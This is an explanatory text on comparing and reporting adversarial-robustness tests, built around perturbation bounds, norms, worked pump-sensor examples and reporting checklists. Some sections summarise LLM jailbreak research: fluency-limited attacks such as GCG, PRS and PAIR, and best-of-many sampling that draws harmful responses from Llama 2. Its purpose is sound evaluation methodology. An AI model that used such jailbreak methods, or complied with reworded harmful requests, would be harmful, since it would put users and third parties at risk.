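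### Combining several attacks

Different attacks often succeed on different inputs, so Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as vulnerable if any attack fools the classifier on it. If one attack succeeds on 20% of inputs and another on 25%, the combined rate is between 25% and 45%.

Scionis and colleagues applied this idea to minimum-norm attacks in July 2026. They ran several attacks on each image and kept the smallest distance that any attack found. They built combinations of attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. Each larger combination extends the smaller one, so adding queries never lowers the measured error. If the error rate is already unacceptable with 4,000 queries, the tester can stop there.

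The experiments used only images, 1,000 per model, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others against AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. Over the whole curve, the largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. At the leaderboard's ℓ∞ bounds, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models and was 0.2 points weaker on average. It therefore makes sense to run a strong bounded attack at the justified bound as well.

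Keeping the smallest distance for each input works for any kind of data if the attacks discard infeasible candidates as they search. The division of queries between attacks probably doesn't carry over to non-image models, because Scionis and colleagues tuned it on image models. Their attacks also need gradients, which tree ensembles don't have.

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023) built 576 attacks, 568 of them new, by recombining the components of known attacks: four losses, three ways of deciding which features matter most, three norms, four optimisers and two optional steps. They ran the attacks on three image datasets and four non-image datasets, of which two cover network traffic, one phishing websites and one malware in computer memory.

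One study plotted the model's accuracy under each attack against the budget used. It then drew a curve of the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget, and ranked the attacks by the area between their curves and this one. No attack was best at every budget. Using the whole curve avoids some misleading results. On MNIST, for example, DeepFool reduced accuracy sharply with very small changes but never brought it below 1%, so a ranking by the budget needed to get below 1% would count it as a failure.

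The lowest curve still understates the worst case, because it uses the best single attack at each budget instead of the best attack for each input. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the inputs, this curve shows an accuracy of 50%, although every input is vulnerable.

Sheatsley and colleagues define the budget as the size of the perturbation plus θ times the computing time, with θ between 0 and 2. The budget measures the perturbation alone only when θ = 0. At other values, a faster computer would change the curve even if the classifier and the perturbations stayed the same. Separate curves for the bound and the search effort are easier to interpret.

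Attack rankings carried over between similar datasets. Under ℓ∞, nearly the same attacks did best on both network-traffic datasets. The rankings for CIFAR-10, a photograph dataset, didn't carry over to any other dataset, so a tester with operational data should choose attacks that worked on similar data rather than on photographs.

Adversarial training also changed which attacks worked best. On MNIST under ℓ2, the ten best attacks against the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against the adversarially trained one. On the malware data, attacks on adversarially trained models did better without a random start in 90% of comparisons. Carlini and colleagues recommend random starts, so a tester should try attacks with and without them. Sheatsley and colleagues did not enforce feasibility rules, so their rankings may not hold for attacks that must produce valid records.

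## Comparing results obtained under different bounds

Many published tests give one success rate at one bound, and the bounds differ between studies. If one fraud detector has a robust error of 30% at ε = 0.1 and another has 40% at ε = 0.2, the second could still be more robust. Testing both at the same bound solves this problem, but their ranking may change at a slightly larger bound.

### Rankings that change with the bound

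Risse and colleagues compared five CIFAR-10 image classifiers with the same small architecture but different training methods. The table gives their robust errors under ℓ∞, with ranks in parentheses.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 60% (5) | 99% (5) | 100% (5) |
| adversarial training | 38% (1) | 68% (3) | 92% (4) |
| provable defence | 43% (3) | 57% (1) | 73% (1) |
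| wide margins plus adversarial training | 42% (2) | 63% (2) | 84% (2) |
| wide margins under two norms at once | 54% (4) | 74% (4) | 91% (3) |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest bound and fourth at the largest. Studies of CIFAR-10 commonly use bounds in this range, so a paper could report any one of the three columns without seeming unusual. Adversarial training goes from leading the provable defence by 5 percentage points to trailing it by 19, which is a large reversal. The one-point gap between third and fourth place at 8/255 is much weaker evidence.

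The pump example can produce the same kind of reversal. Suppose the engineer builds a second classifier from four better sensors, whose readings lie on average 0.8 standard deviations to the correct side instead of 0.4. With a weight of 0.5 on each sensor, its robust error under ℓ∞ is Φ(2ε − 1.6), while the original's is Φ(5ε − 2).

| ε | 25-feature classifier | Four-feature classifier |
|---|---|---|
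| 0 | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 0.075 | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 0.15 | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| 0.3 | 30.9% | 15.9% |

The curves cross at ε = 0.133. The noise-based bound for this pump was 0.075, so the 25-feature classifier is better if the noise estimate is right and slightly worse if the true noise is twice the estimate. An engineer who trusts the estimate only to within a factor of two can't rank the classifiers. A crossing at 0.6 would hardly matter, because 0.6 is eight times the noise-based bound.

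Changing the norm can remove a crossing. Under ℓ2, the two robust errors are Φ(ε − 2) and Φ(ε − 1.6), so the 25-feature classifier is better at every bound. Risse and colleagues give an opposite example, in which the curves of two linear classifiers cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. In their experiments, one classifier was also more robust than another at an ℓ∞ bound of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 bound of 0.1, both of which are typical bounds in the literature.

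### Why no single bound can settle a ranking

Risse and colleagues prove that two classifiers' robust error curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of bounds with no value in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier has the lower robust error at every bound on the first list and the other does at every bound on the second.

The construction uses single numbers as inputs, so the result does not depend on images. Eight machines, each with one sensor reading, illustrate this. The four normal machines have readings of −0.75, −0.75, −0.55 and −0.55, and the four faulty ones have readings of 0.45, 0.65, 0.65 and 1.5. A low-threshold classifier switches from "normal" to "faulty" at −0.4, and a high-threshold classifier does so at 0.4. Both label all eight machines correctly.

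An attacker with a bound of up to 0.4 can fool the low-threshold classifier only on normal machines, because every faulty reading is at least 0.85 from that classifier's threshold. The high-threshold classifier can be fooled only on faulty machines. Each robustness curve depends on a different half of the data, so moving the readings in one half changes one curve without affecting the other.

| ε | Low-threshold error | High-threshold error | More robust |
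|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 12.5% | low threshold |
| 0.2 | 25% | 12.5% | high threshold |
| 0.3 | 25% | 37.5% | low threshold |
| 0.4 | 50% | 37.5% | high threshold |

The theorem shows that such data exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that crossings happen in practice, although they come from only five small networks.

Risse and colleagues also reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 gave results for a single bound, five for a few bounds and five for a wide range. Three of the five papers with a wide range analysed randomised smoothing, which produces a certified distance for each input and therefore a curve of results across bounds. The count is six years old and may not describe current practice.

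### Looser limits that looked like a better attack

The bound can also determine which of two attacks looks stronger. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms until a text classifier errs. TextFooler makes the most promising replacements one at a time, while GeneticAttack combines and mutates candidate texts. The paper that introduced TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the one that introduced GeneticAttack.

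Text has no obvious norm, so TextFooler and GeneticAttack use minimum similarity scores as their bound. They represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and score the similarity of two words by the angle between their embeddings. A score of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. TextFooler required a score of only 0.5 for each replacement, while GeneticAttack required 0.75. TextFooler also compared the original and altered sentences in a similar way.

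Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning of a passage, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They avoided asking how similar the two passages were, because passages that differ by a few words can look similar and mean different things. They proposed a minimum average of 4, but TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler had replaced "riveting" with "baffling", so a classifier that then labels the review negative may well be right.

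Morris and colleagues then used human judgements to choose stricter limits of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They kept TextFooler's search method and added a grammar checker. They attacked BERT, a language model from 2018, fine-tuned for each dataset.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original / stricter limits | Attack success, original / stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 / 4.06 | 85.0% / 13.9% |
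| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 / 3.94 | 93.2% / 5.3% |
| Movie Review sentences | 3.37 / 4.18 | 86.6% / 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | 94.5% / 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | 95.1% / 14.8% |

Success had to fall or stay the same, since the stricter limits only remove rewrites that TextFooler allowed before. The size of the fall is important because it means most of the original successes relied on changes that the stricter limits reject. The altered sentences also became harder to spot. On the Movie Review data, people told them from real ones with 69.2% accuracy under the original limits and 58.8% under the stricter ones. Guessing would give 50%.

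The three limits had very different effects. On the Yelp data, the success rate rose from 5.3% to 74.6% without the word limit, to 22.9% without the sentence limit, and only to 5.8% without the grammar check. Readers therefore need the thresholds, because they can tell little about how strict a test was from a description such as "grammatical rewrites with similar meaning".

To find out which search method was better, Morris and colleagues ran both under the same limits, using 1,000 Movie Review sentences.

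| Search method | Success under TextFooler's limits | Success under stricter limits | Average queries, original / stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.1% | 10.6% | 77 / 27 |
| GeneticAttack | 95.0% | 12.0% | 3,226 / 4,432 |

GeneticAttack's search did slightly better under both sets of limits, so TextFooler's apparent lead came from its looser limits. Changing the limits moved the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with 4 points or fewer for changing the search method. Comparisons between attacks in *TabAttackBench* may be misleading for the same reason, because it ran some at a bound of 0.3 and others at 1.

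GeneticAttack's lead is less certain than the effect of the limits. Under the stricter limits, the lead is about 14 sentences in 1,000, which is within the sampling margin for two independent samples of that size. The paper also reports TextFooler's success on this dataset as 86.6% in one experiment and 91.1% in another, a larger gap than that between the search methods. GeneticAttack used at least 40 times as many queries, and with equal limits on queries, TextFooler might well have done better.

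### Language-model attacks under one fluency limit

A common limit doesn't always change the ranking. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compares five methods of jailbreaking, which means rewording a harmful request so that a chatbot complies with it. Some of the methods produce fluent text and others gibberish, and earlier papers measured them by different combinations of fluency, length, running time and number of queries.

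Boreiko and colleagues limited all five by how unusual their text was. They counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens (words or parts of words) occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. They used these counts to calculate perplexity, the geometric mean of one over each token's probability given the token before it. If every token in a passage had a one-in-100 chance of following the previous one, the perplexity would be 100. They set the maximum perplexity for any window of eight tokens at 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

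They also modified each attack to search for text within the limit. This mattered most for PRS and GCG, the two methods that produce gibberish, because the filter rejected almost all of their original output. Applying the limit only to finished attacks would have put both at or near the bottom of the ranking. After the modification, PRS averaged an 82% success rate over ten models, down from 89% with no limit, and GCG fell from 28% to 24%. PAIR, which uses a language model to write fluent requests, stayed at 13%.

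The five attacks therefore ranked the same by average success with and without the limit. But the limit is very permissive, since it has to admit almost all ordinary text, including computer code, and a stricter limit might have changed the order. The limit also depends only on how common the token pairs are, not on whether a person would find the text natural, so these results can't be compared with those of Morris and colleagues. Boreiko and colleagues reported each attack's computation separately, which keeps search effort distinct from the bound.

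### Two studies of one time-series archive

Researchers who classify time series often test on the UCR archive, a public collection of datasets that includes heartbeats, engine noise and electricity use. Two attack studies can both use the archive and still not be comparable.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks on one type of neural network, using 85 of these datasets. It allowed each point in a series to move by up to 0.1, a value chosen "heuristically", following earlier image papers. The fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average, and the basic iterative method, which takes several smaller steps, reduced it by 56.89%.

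*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven attacks, including these two, on three datasets and three classifiers, with ε set to 0.25 for every attack. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 71% to 85% of inputs.

| | 2019 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 85 | 3 |
| Classifiers | ResNet | TCN, InceptionTime, MiniRocket |
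| Stated bound | ℓ∞, 0.1 | ℓ2, 0.25 |
| Reason for the bound | custom in image research | success levels off near it |
| Result reported | fall in accuracy | attack success rate |

These results don't show that time-series classifiers became easier to fool between 2019 and 2025. They also use different measures, which can give different values for the same attack. In the ten-input example at the start, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points but the attack success rate was 50%.

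The bounds can't be ranked either, because each allows some perturbations that the other excludes, even though 0.25 looks like the looser bound. A shift of 0.1 at all 500 points of an engine-noise recording is within the 2019 limit, but its ℓ2 size is 2.24, nine times the stated limit of the 2025 study. The 2025 limit, however, allows a change of 0.25 to a single point, which exceeds the 2019 limit.

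The ℓ2 perturbation sizes that Gu and colleagues report also cast doubt on whether 0.25 was the real ℓ2 limit in the 2025 study. They run from 4.59 to 24.12, at least 18 times the limit. If 0.25 applied to each point instead, a perturbation of size 24.12 would need a series of more than 9,300 points, but the series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues describe have between 24 and 720. The sizes may be in different units from the bound. Until someone resolves this, readers can't convert the 2025 success rates to another bound.

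Even within the 2019 study, the same ε allows more change on some datasets than on others. The shortest series, 24 hourly readings of Italian electricity demand, was the second hardest to attack, and in one example the fast gradient sign method needed an ε of at least 0.3 to succeed. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that a short series gives the attacker fewer points to change. An ℓ∞ bound of 0.1 allows an ℓ2 size of up to 0.49 over 24 points and 2.68 over 720 points. The low success rate on the short series may therefore have little to do with how well the network learned the task.

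Some conclusions within each study are sounder. In the 2019 study, the iterative method beat the one-step method on the same network, datasets and bound, so the difference comes from the search. In the 2025 study, the attack by Gu and colleagues had the smallest average ℓ2 size in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and the highest success rate in six of them. Succeeding more often with smaller changes is an advantage whatever the units. In the other three combinations, a rival attack succeeded slightly more often with larger changes, and only curves of success rate against perturbation size could show which attack is better at equal size.

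Together, the two studies show that several kinds of time-series classifier make many errors when an attacker can change the recorded values by amounts researchers consider small. Neither study based its bound on a sensor's accuracy, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed if its changes stayed within the noise of a real instrument.

### Attempts, judges and test questions

Tests of generative AI systems raise similar problems. In AI red teaming, people or software probe a system for undesirable behaviour, and many studies report the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when such success rates can be compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and require that the two probabilities be worth comparing and that each rate measure its own probability accurately.

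They say that a threat model has to specify the attacker's constraints, resources and information, but they don't discuss norms or perturbation size. If two attacks differ in any of these three specifications, their success rates estimate different things, just as success rates at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 do.

Most of Chouldechova and colleagues' evidence about constraints concerns the number of attempts. One earlier study reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for GCG, but it sampled 392 responses per request for its own method (eight from each of 49 settings) and only one for GCG. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also score GCG on the best of 392 of the 500 candidate prompts it produces as it runs.

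Researchers tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending harmful requests to Llama 2, a 2023 language model, without any jailbreak and with a setting that makes its responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of 50 responses counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although that study used a different system for judging success.

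The number of attempts is part of the search effort, not the perturbation bound. Many classifiers of sensor readings or transactions always return the same output for the same input, so further attempts help an attacker only if each one changes the input. Random restarts do change it, so a test with 100 restarts isn't comparable to a test with one.

The paper's other points are about measurement and would apply even if every attacker had the same limits. One is that the test questions may not represent the harm they are meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier benchmark and found that answering would clearly violate the developer's policy in only one case.

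Another is that the judge, usually a language model that decides whether a response is harmful, may make different errors on different systems. In one of their examples, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successes on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second system, the corresponding figures are 90% and 30%.

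A test on labelled sensor data usually needs no such judge, because the true label is on record. But the software that checks feasibility can cause the same problem. If it wrongly rejects more altered records in one dataset than in another, the success rates will differ even if the classifiers are equally robust and the bounds are equal.

### Comparisons that remain valid

Results at different bounds can still support a conclusion if one test allows every perturbation that the other allows, because worst-case error can't fall when the allowed set grows.

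A tester comparing two classifiers in this way should use robust error, because the denominator of an attack success rate depends on the classifier's clean accuracy. The tester should also use the same test inputs for both classifiers, or at least inputs from the same population.

Suppose one team reports a robust error of 30.9% for the 25-feature pump classifier at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, and another reports 21.2% for the four-feature classifier at 0.4. A larger bound gives the attacker more freedom, so the four-feature classifier's error at 0.3 is at most 21.2%, and the 25-feature classifier's error at 0.4 is at least 30.9%. The four-feature classifier is therefore more robust at every bound from 0.3 to 0.4. The teams' results don't show which classifier is more robust at smaller bounds, and at 0.075 the 25-feature classifier is better.

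Suppose the teams report an error rate of 5.2% for the 25-feature classifier at a bound of 0.075 and 9.7% for the four-feature classifier at 0.15. The 25-feature classifier made fewer errors, but its attacker also had less freedom, so its lower error could come from either the classifier or the bound. Readers can't tell from these two results which classifier does better at the same bound. The 25-feature classifier has the lower error at 0.075 (5.2% against 7.4%) but the higher error at 0.15 (10.6% against 9.7%).

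The same reasoning works across different units and feasibility rules if the tester can show that one set of allowed changes contains the other. A min-max bound of 0.1 allows every change that a standardised bound of 0.3 allows if every feature's range is at least three standard deviations. A test without feasibility rules allows every change that the same test allows with them, so its worst-case error is an upper limit on the error from feasible attacks.

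For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds, a standard inequality shows which set contains the other. For a perturbation of d features,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞.

The left side is the earlier result that an ℓ∞ bound of ε contains an ℓ2 bound of ε. The right side holds because the squares of d changes, each of size at most ε, add up to at most dε², so an ℓ2 bound of √d·ε contains both.

With 25 features, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.1 lies between ℓ2 bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. The 25-feature classifier has a robust error of 2.9% at the smaller ℓ2 bound and 6.7% at the larger, so its ℓ∞ error must lie between these figures. It is 6.7%, the top of the range, because the classifier weights all features equally and the most effective attack therefore moves each by the same amount. With 1,000 features, the two ℓ2 bounds would differ by a factor of almost 32, and the range of possible errors would usually be too wide to be useful.

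Most of this reasoning is unnecessary if both classifiers have robustness curves in the same norm and units, because a reader can compare them at any bound that both curves cover. At a bound between two measured points, the worst-case error lies between the errors at those points. At a bound of 0.2, the 25-feature pump classifier's error is therefore between 10.6% and 30.9%, and the four-feature classifier's is between 9.7% and 15.9%. These ranges overlap, so ranking the two classifiers at 0.2 requires another measurement.

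A weak attack can invalidate a comparison that looks sound. Measured errors are only lower limits on the worst case, so the comparison depends mainly on how strong the attack on the apparently more robust classifier was. In the first pump comparison, a better attack on the 25-feature classifier could only raise its 30.9% error and strengthen the conclusion. But if the attack on the four-feature classifier missed many successful perturbations, its true error at 0.4 could be 45% instead of 21.2%, and the ranking would no longer follow. Similarly, the provable defence's lead on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depends on its measured 73% being close to the worst case.

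The engine-noise data in the 2019 time-series study show how the containment argument can fail. As ε grew, the one-step attack stopped fooling the network, while the iterative attack reduced the same network's accuracy almost to zero. If one team had run the iterative attack at a moderate bound and another the one-step attack at a large one, the argument could have led to the false conclusion that the second team's network was more robust, even though both had tested the same network. A certificate avoids this risk. If a verifier proves that the four-feature classifier's error at 0.4 is at most 25%, that classifier is more robust than one with a measured error of 30.9% at 0.3, apart from sampling error, however weak the attacks were.

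## What a report of an attack must state

Suppose a maintenance manager reads that an attack on the pump classifier "succeeded on 29% of inputs". To judge the risk, the manager needs to know whether anyone could make the changes the attack made, and can't tell without knowing how large they were.

Very different combinations of classifier and bound give the same 29% success rate. The 25-feature classifier has this rate when an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations, and also under an ℓ1 bound of 7.5. The four-feature classifier reaches it at an ℓ∞ bound of about 0.58. A tester could get 29%, or nearly any other rate, by choosing the bound.

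Claims of robustness have the same problem. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, such a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In one of their examples, the claim is that a defence withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. A researcher who fools the defence with ℓ∞ changes of less than 0.1 has learned something useful but hasn't refuted the claim, because such a change can exceed 1.5 in ℓ2 size when the input has more than 225 features.

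### The list

| What to state | What can go wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Norm | At ε = 0.3, the pump's robust error is 30.9% under ℓ∞ but 2.6% under ℓ1. |
| Size of the bound | The same classifier could have almost any success rate. |
| Units | At ε = 0.3, the temperature could move by 0.3 °C, 1.2 °C or 30 °C. |
| Where in the pipeline the bound applies | The altered inputs may be ones that preprocessing can never produce. In the naive attack on the CERN classifier, 199 of 268 apparent successes disappeared for such reasons. |
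| Features the attacker can change | A reader may be worried about three sensors when the test altered all 25. With three, the pump's robust error at ε = 0.3 is 3.4%. |
| Reason for the size | Nobody can tell whether an attacker or a fault could cause a change that large. |
| Feasibility checks | Impossible records may count as successes. On the bank-marketing data, stricter rules cut the success rate from about 78% to 30% at the same ε. |
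| Denominator | If a classifier is wrong on 29% of inputs before the attack, an attack that does nothing can score 29%. |
| Attack, attacker's knowledge and search effort | A low rate may come from a weak search. One botnet detector's robust accuracy fell from 94% to zero when the search ran ten times as long. |
| Results at several bounds | A reader who expects a stronger or weaker attacker can't use the result. |

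A report should also give the clean accuracy, because a reader may have to weigh errors under attack against errors when there is no attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a comparison of image classifiers that weighs the two. One defended model was worth using instead of the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

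The same calculation works for the two pump classifiers. Without an attack, the 25-feature classifier is wrong on 2.3% of readings and the four-feature one on 5.5%. At ε = 0.3, the error rates are 30.9% and 15.9%, so the four-feature classifier makes fewer errors overall only if an attacker alters more than about 18% of the readings. At the noise-based bound of 0.075, the 25-feature classifier makes fewer errors however many readings are altered. A reader needs the clean accuracy, the bound and the robust error to work this out.

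Carlini and colleagues ask testers to report every attack setting, above all the number of iterations, and how they chose it. They prefer a short table of different attacks, each adapted to the model, to a long table of near-identical ones. They also recommend publishing the code and the trained model. When some of them re-examined a set of published defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

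### The pump result as a complete statement

The 29% comes from the formula for an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, but the engineer measured 30% at that bound, and the report should give the measured figure. With some further invented details, a complete statement might read:

> The classifier labelled 300 of 307 test readings correctly, and the attack ran on those 300. The attacker knows the model's weights and can change all 25 features, as someone in control of the gateway could. Each feature can move by at most ε times its within-class standard deviation in the training data (an ℓ∞ bound). The bound applies after the software computes the vibration spectrum and before it rescales the features. The main bound is ε = 0.075, which is three standard deviations of the sensor noise during steady running and allows the temperature to change by 0.3 °C. At this bound, the attack succeeded on 9 of the 300 readings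 (3.0%, 95% interval 1.6% to 5.6%). Adding the seven original errors gives a robust error of 16/307, or 5.2%. The attack succeeded on 4 readings at half the main bound, 25 at twice the bound, 90 at four times, 251 at eight times and all 300 at sixteen times. The attack moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction. For a linear classifier, no other attack within the bound does better, so more search would not raise these rates. Every altered value stayed within its sensor's range, and the pump has no alarm that compares sensors. The test did not check whether a real vibration signal could produce the altered spectra, so the rate for feasible attacks may be lower.

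The manager can now see that the 29% success rate was measured at four times the bound that the engineer could justify, and that the rate at the justified bound is 3%. The manager can also tell from the admission about the spectra in which direction the result could be wrong.

An abstract is too short to include all of this, but it can give the main facts in one sentence: "An attacker who can shift all 25 features by up to 0.075 standard deviations each, three times the sensor noise, makes the classifier mislabel 3% of the readings it otherwise gets right, and 30% when the bound is four times as large."

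### Reporting a minimum-norm attack

For a minimum-norm attack, the report should give the distribution of perturbation sizes instead of a single success rate. These are the exact values for the 25-feature pump classifier under ℓ∞, over the readings it labels correctly without an attack:

| Share of readings | Fooled by a perturbation of at most |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
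| 75% | 0.54 |
| 95% | 0.73 |

A reader who thinks an attacker could shift the features by 0.28 standard deviations can see that a quarter of the readings are vulnerable. Even noise-sized changes succeed on 3% of the readings, but the median alone could suggest that such changes are harmless, because at 0.41 it is more than five times the noise-based bound. A report that gives the median should therefore also give the share of inputs vulnerable within the justified bound, or some low percentiles.

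The report should also state how many inputs the attack failed on. In the earlier example with eight inputs, the distances ran from 0.02 to 0.7, with a mean of 0.196. Suppose a weaker attack finds the same distances for six of the inputs but fails on the two hardest. The mean over its successes is 0.095, so it appears to need perturbations about half as large. The median avoids this problem if the tester counts each failure as larger than any measured distance, which gives 0.12 for both attacks.

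The report must also name the norm that the attack minimised, because the change it found may be much larger than necessary in other norms. For an average pump reading, an ℓ1 attack may return a change with an ℓ∞ size of 10, when 0.4 would be enough.

### What authors of tabular attacks address

The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues gives some idea of how often papers address these conditions. They searched for papers in February and March 2025 and kept 53 that proposed new attacks on models for tabular data. They recorded which of eight practical considerations each study built into its attack or experiments.

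| Consideration | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| how often the attack succeeds | 53 |
| whether the altered records are feasible | 44 |
| whether the datasets suit the threat | 30 |
| how the attack fares against defences | 19 |
| time, queries or other resources used | 18 |
| whether the attack carries over to other models | 15 |
| whether the altered records look plausible | 11 |
| whether the true label stays the same | 6 |

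No study covered all eight, and 49 of the 53 covered two to five. Every study measured success, but only 18 addressed the effort behind it, so it is often difficult to tell how extensively an attack searched.

Of the 53 studies, 38 kept values within valid types and ranges, 33 protected features that the attacker can't change and 28 dealt with relations between features, but only 13 applied all three kinds of feasibility rule. These counts are approximate, since the overlaps that the review reports add up to 48 studies with at least one kind of rule, rather than the 44 given for feasibility.

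Thirteen studies relied at least partly on indirect methods, mostly generative models, to keep related features consistent. A generative model learns to produce records that resemble its training data, but they may still break the rules for valid records. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 99% of the generated records broke at least one rule. A report should therefore state how many altered records passed an explicit check of the rules, even if the attack was supposed to produce only realistic records.

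The review found that 34 studies used a norm in the attack's objective and 12 reported statistics on the norms of their altered records. It does not count how many stated their perturbation bound. Neither number gives that count, because an attack can minimise a norm without setting a limit, and a study that states a limit may not report the sizes of the resulting changes.

A report should include the formula for its measure of success, because the name can mislead. Six studies reported an "evasion increase rate", which the review defines as the model's accuracy on altered records divided by its accuracy on the originals. By that formula, an attack that does nothing scores 1 and one that always succeeds scores 0, although the name suggests that a higher score means a more successful attack. Only one study, on credit scoring, measured success by the money the bank lost, which is closer to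 what a bank needs to know.

Public code could fill some of these gaps, but the review's tables list it for only 21 of the 61 attacks. The review left out studies that only ran existing attacks, so its counts describe how researchers present new methods and may not hold for tests companies run on their own systems.

### Standards and law

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks by stage, describes its guidance as voluntary and creating no legal requirement, so it does not oblige anyone to state a bound. It also does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application, so a tester can't look up a tolerable success rate there.

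The publication offers a shared vocabulary. It classifies attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also gives each class of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion. A report that uses these terms makes much of the threat model clear. But the size of the perturbation is not one of the five dimensions, so a tester can classify an attack correctly and still leave out the bound.

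Article 15 of the EU AI Act concerns the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series concerns the robustness of neural networks. Anyone who has to comply with either should check the current text for reporting requirements before choosing a report format.

### Attackers who ignore the bound

Even a complete report describes an attacker who keeps to the bound, which real attackers have no reason to do. Gilmer and colleagues made this objection to the research on defences. They found that well over 50 papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it by up to ε in some norm. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example.

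Their examples include attackers with other concerns. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to evade a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The author of malicious software needs a program that works and evades the detector, and doesn't care how far its features are from those of an earlier program. An attacker may not need to change anything if some ordinary inputs already fool the classifier. The pump classifier mislabels 2.3% of unaltered readings, so someone who could submit real readings at will would need about 44 tries on average to get one mislabeled.

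Gilmer and colleagues also tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits despite ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They altered only background pixels that were not close to the digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Another attack, which needed no knowledge of the model, drew a line at a random angle across the image and succeeded after a median of six queries. A larger ε would not have solved the problem, because the background changes were so large in every norm that a bound wide enough to include them would also have included images of other digits.

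Similarly, an attacker who controls the gateway could replace a faulty pump's readings with readings recorded from a healthy one. This would usually change at least one feature by more than three standard deviations, far outside any bound in the engineer's test, and the classifier would label the pump "normal".

A stated bound describes the test and does not predict what a real attacker will do. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm bounds are "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defend them because a precise limit lets researchers define robustness and, in principle, compute it. They add that a classifier that fails under a norm bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

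This reply is enough for noise and faults, because there is no attacker to predict. The purpose of the test, as in the CERN test, is to find the worst case among changes that could happen by chance, which random testing may never find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

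The reply also works fairly well when the bound comes from something that really limits an attacker, such as which sensors they can reach or the price of another stolen card. Gilmer and colleagues object mainly to bounds without a realistic reason, and they exempt an earlier study of spam filters that gave one for limiting the number of changed features. Clearly stating a bound borrowed from image research doesn't make it relevant to a fraud detector.

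Failure under a norm bound implies failure in practice if a real attacker could make the changes that the test allows. This is less likely for operational data than for images. Anyone who can upload a photograph can alter its pixels, but a small, uncoordinated change to grid readings may set off an alarm, and a small change to a loan record may break the lender's rules. A high success rate on operational data is therefore poor evidence that a real attack would work, unless the changes were checked for feasibility.

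A low success rate does not show that a system is secure either, as the digit experiment demonstrates and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. A report should therefore name the likely attacks that its bound leaves out. The pump statement needs one more sentence: "This test does not cover an attacker who replays a recording of a healthy pump."
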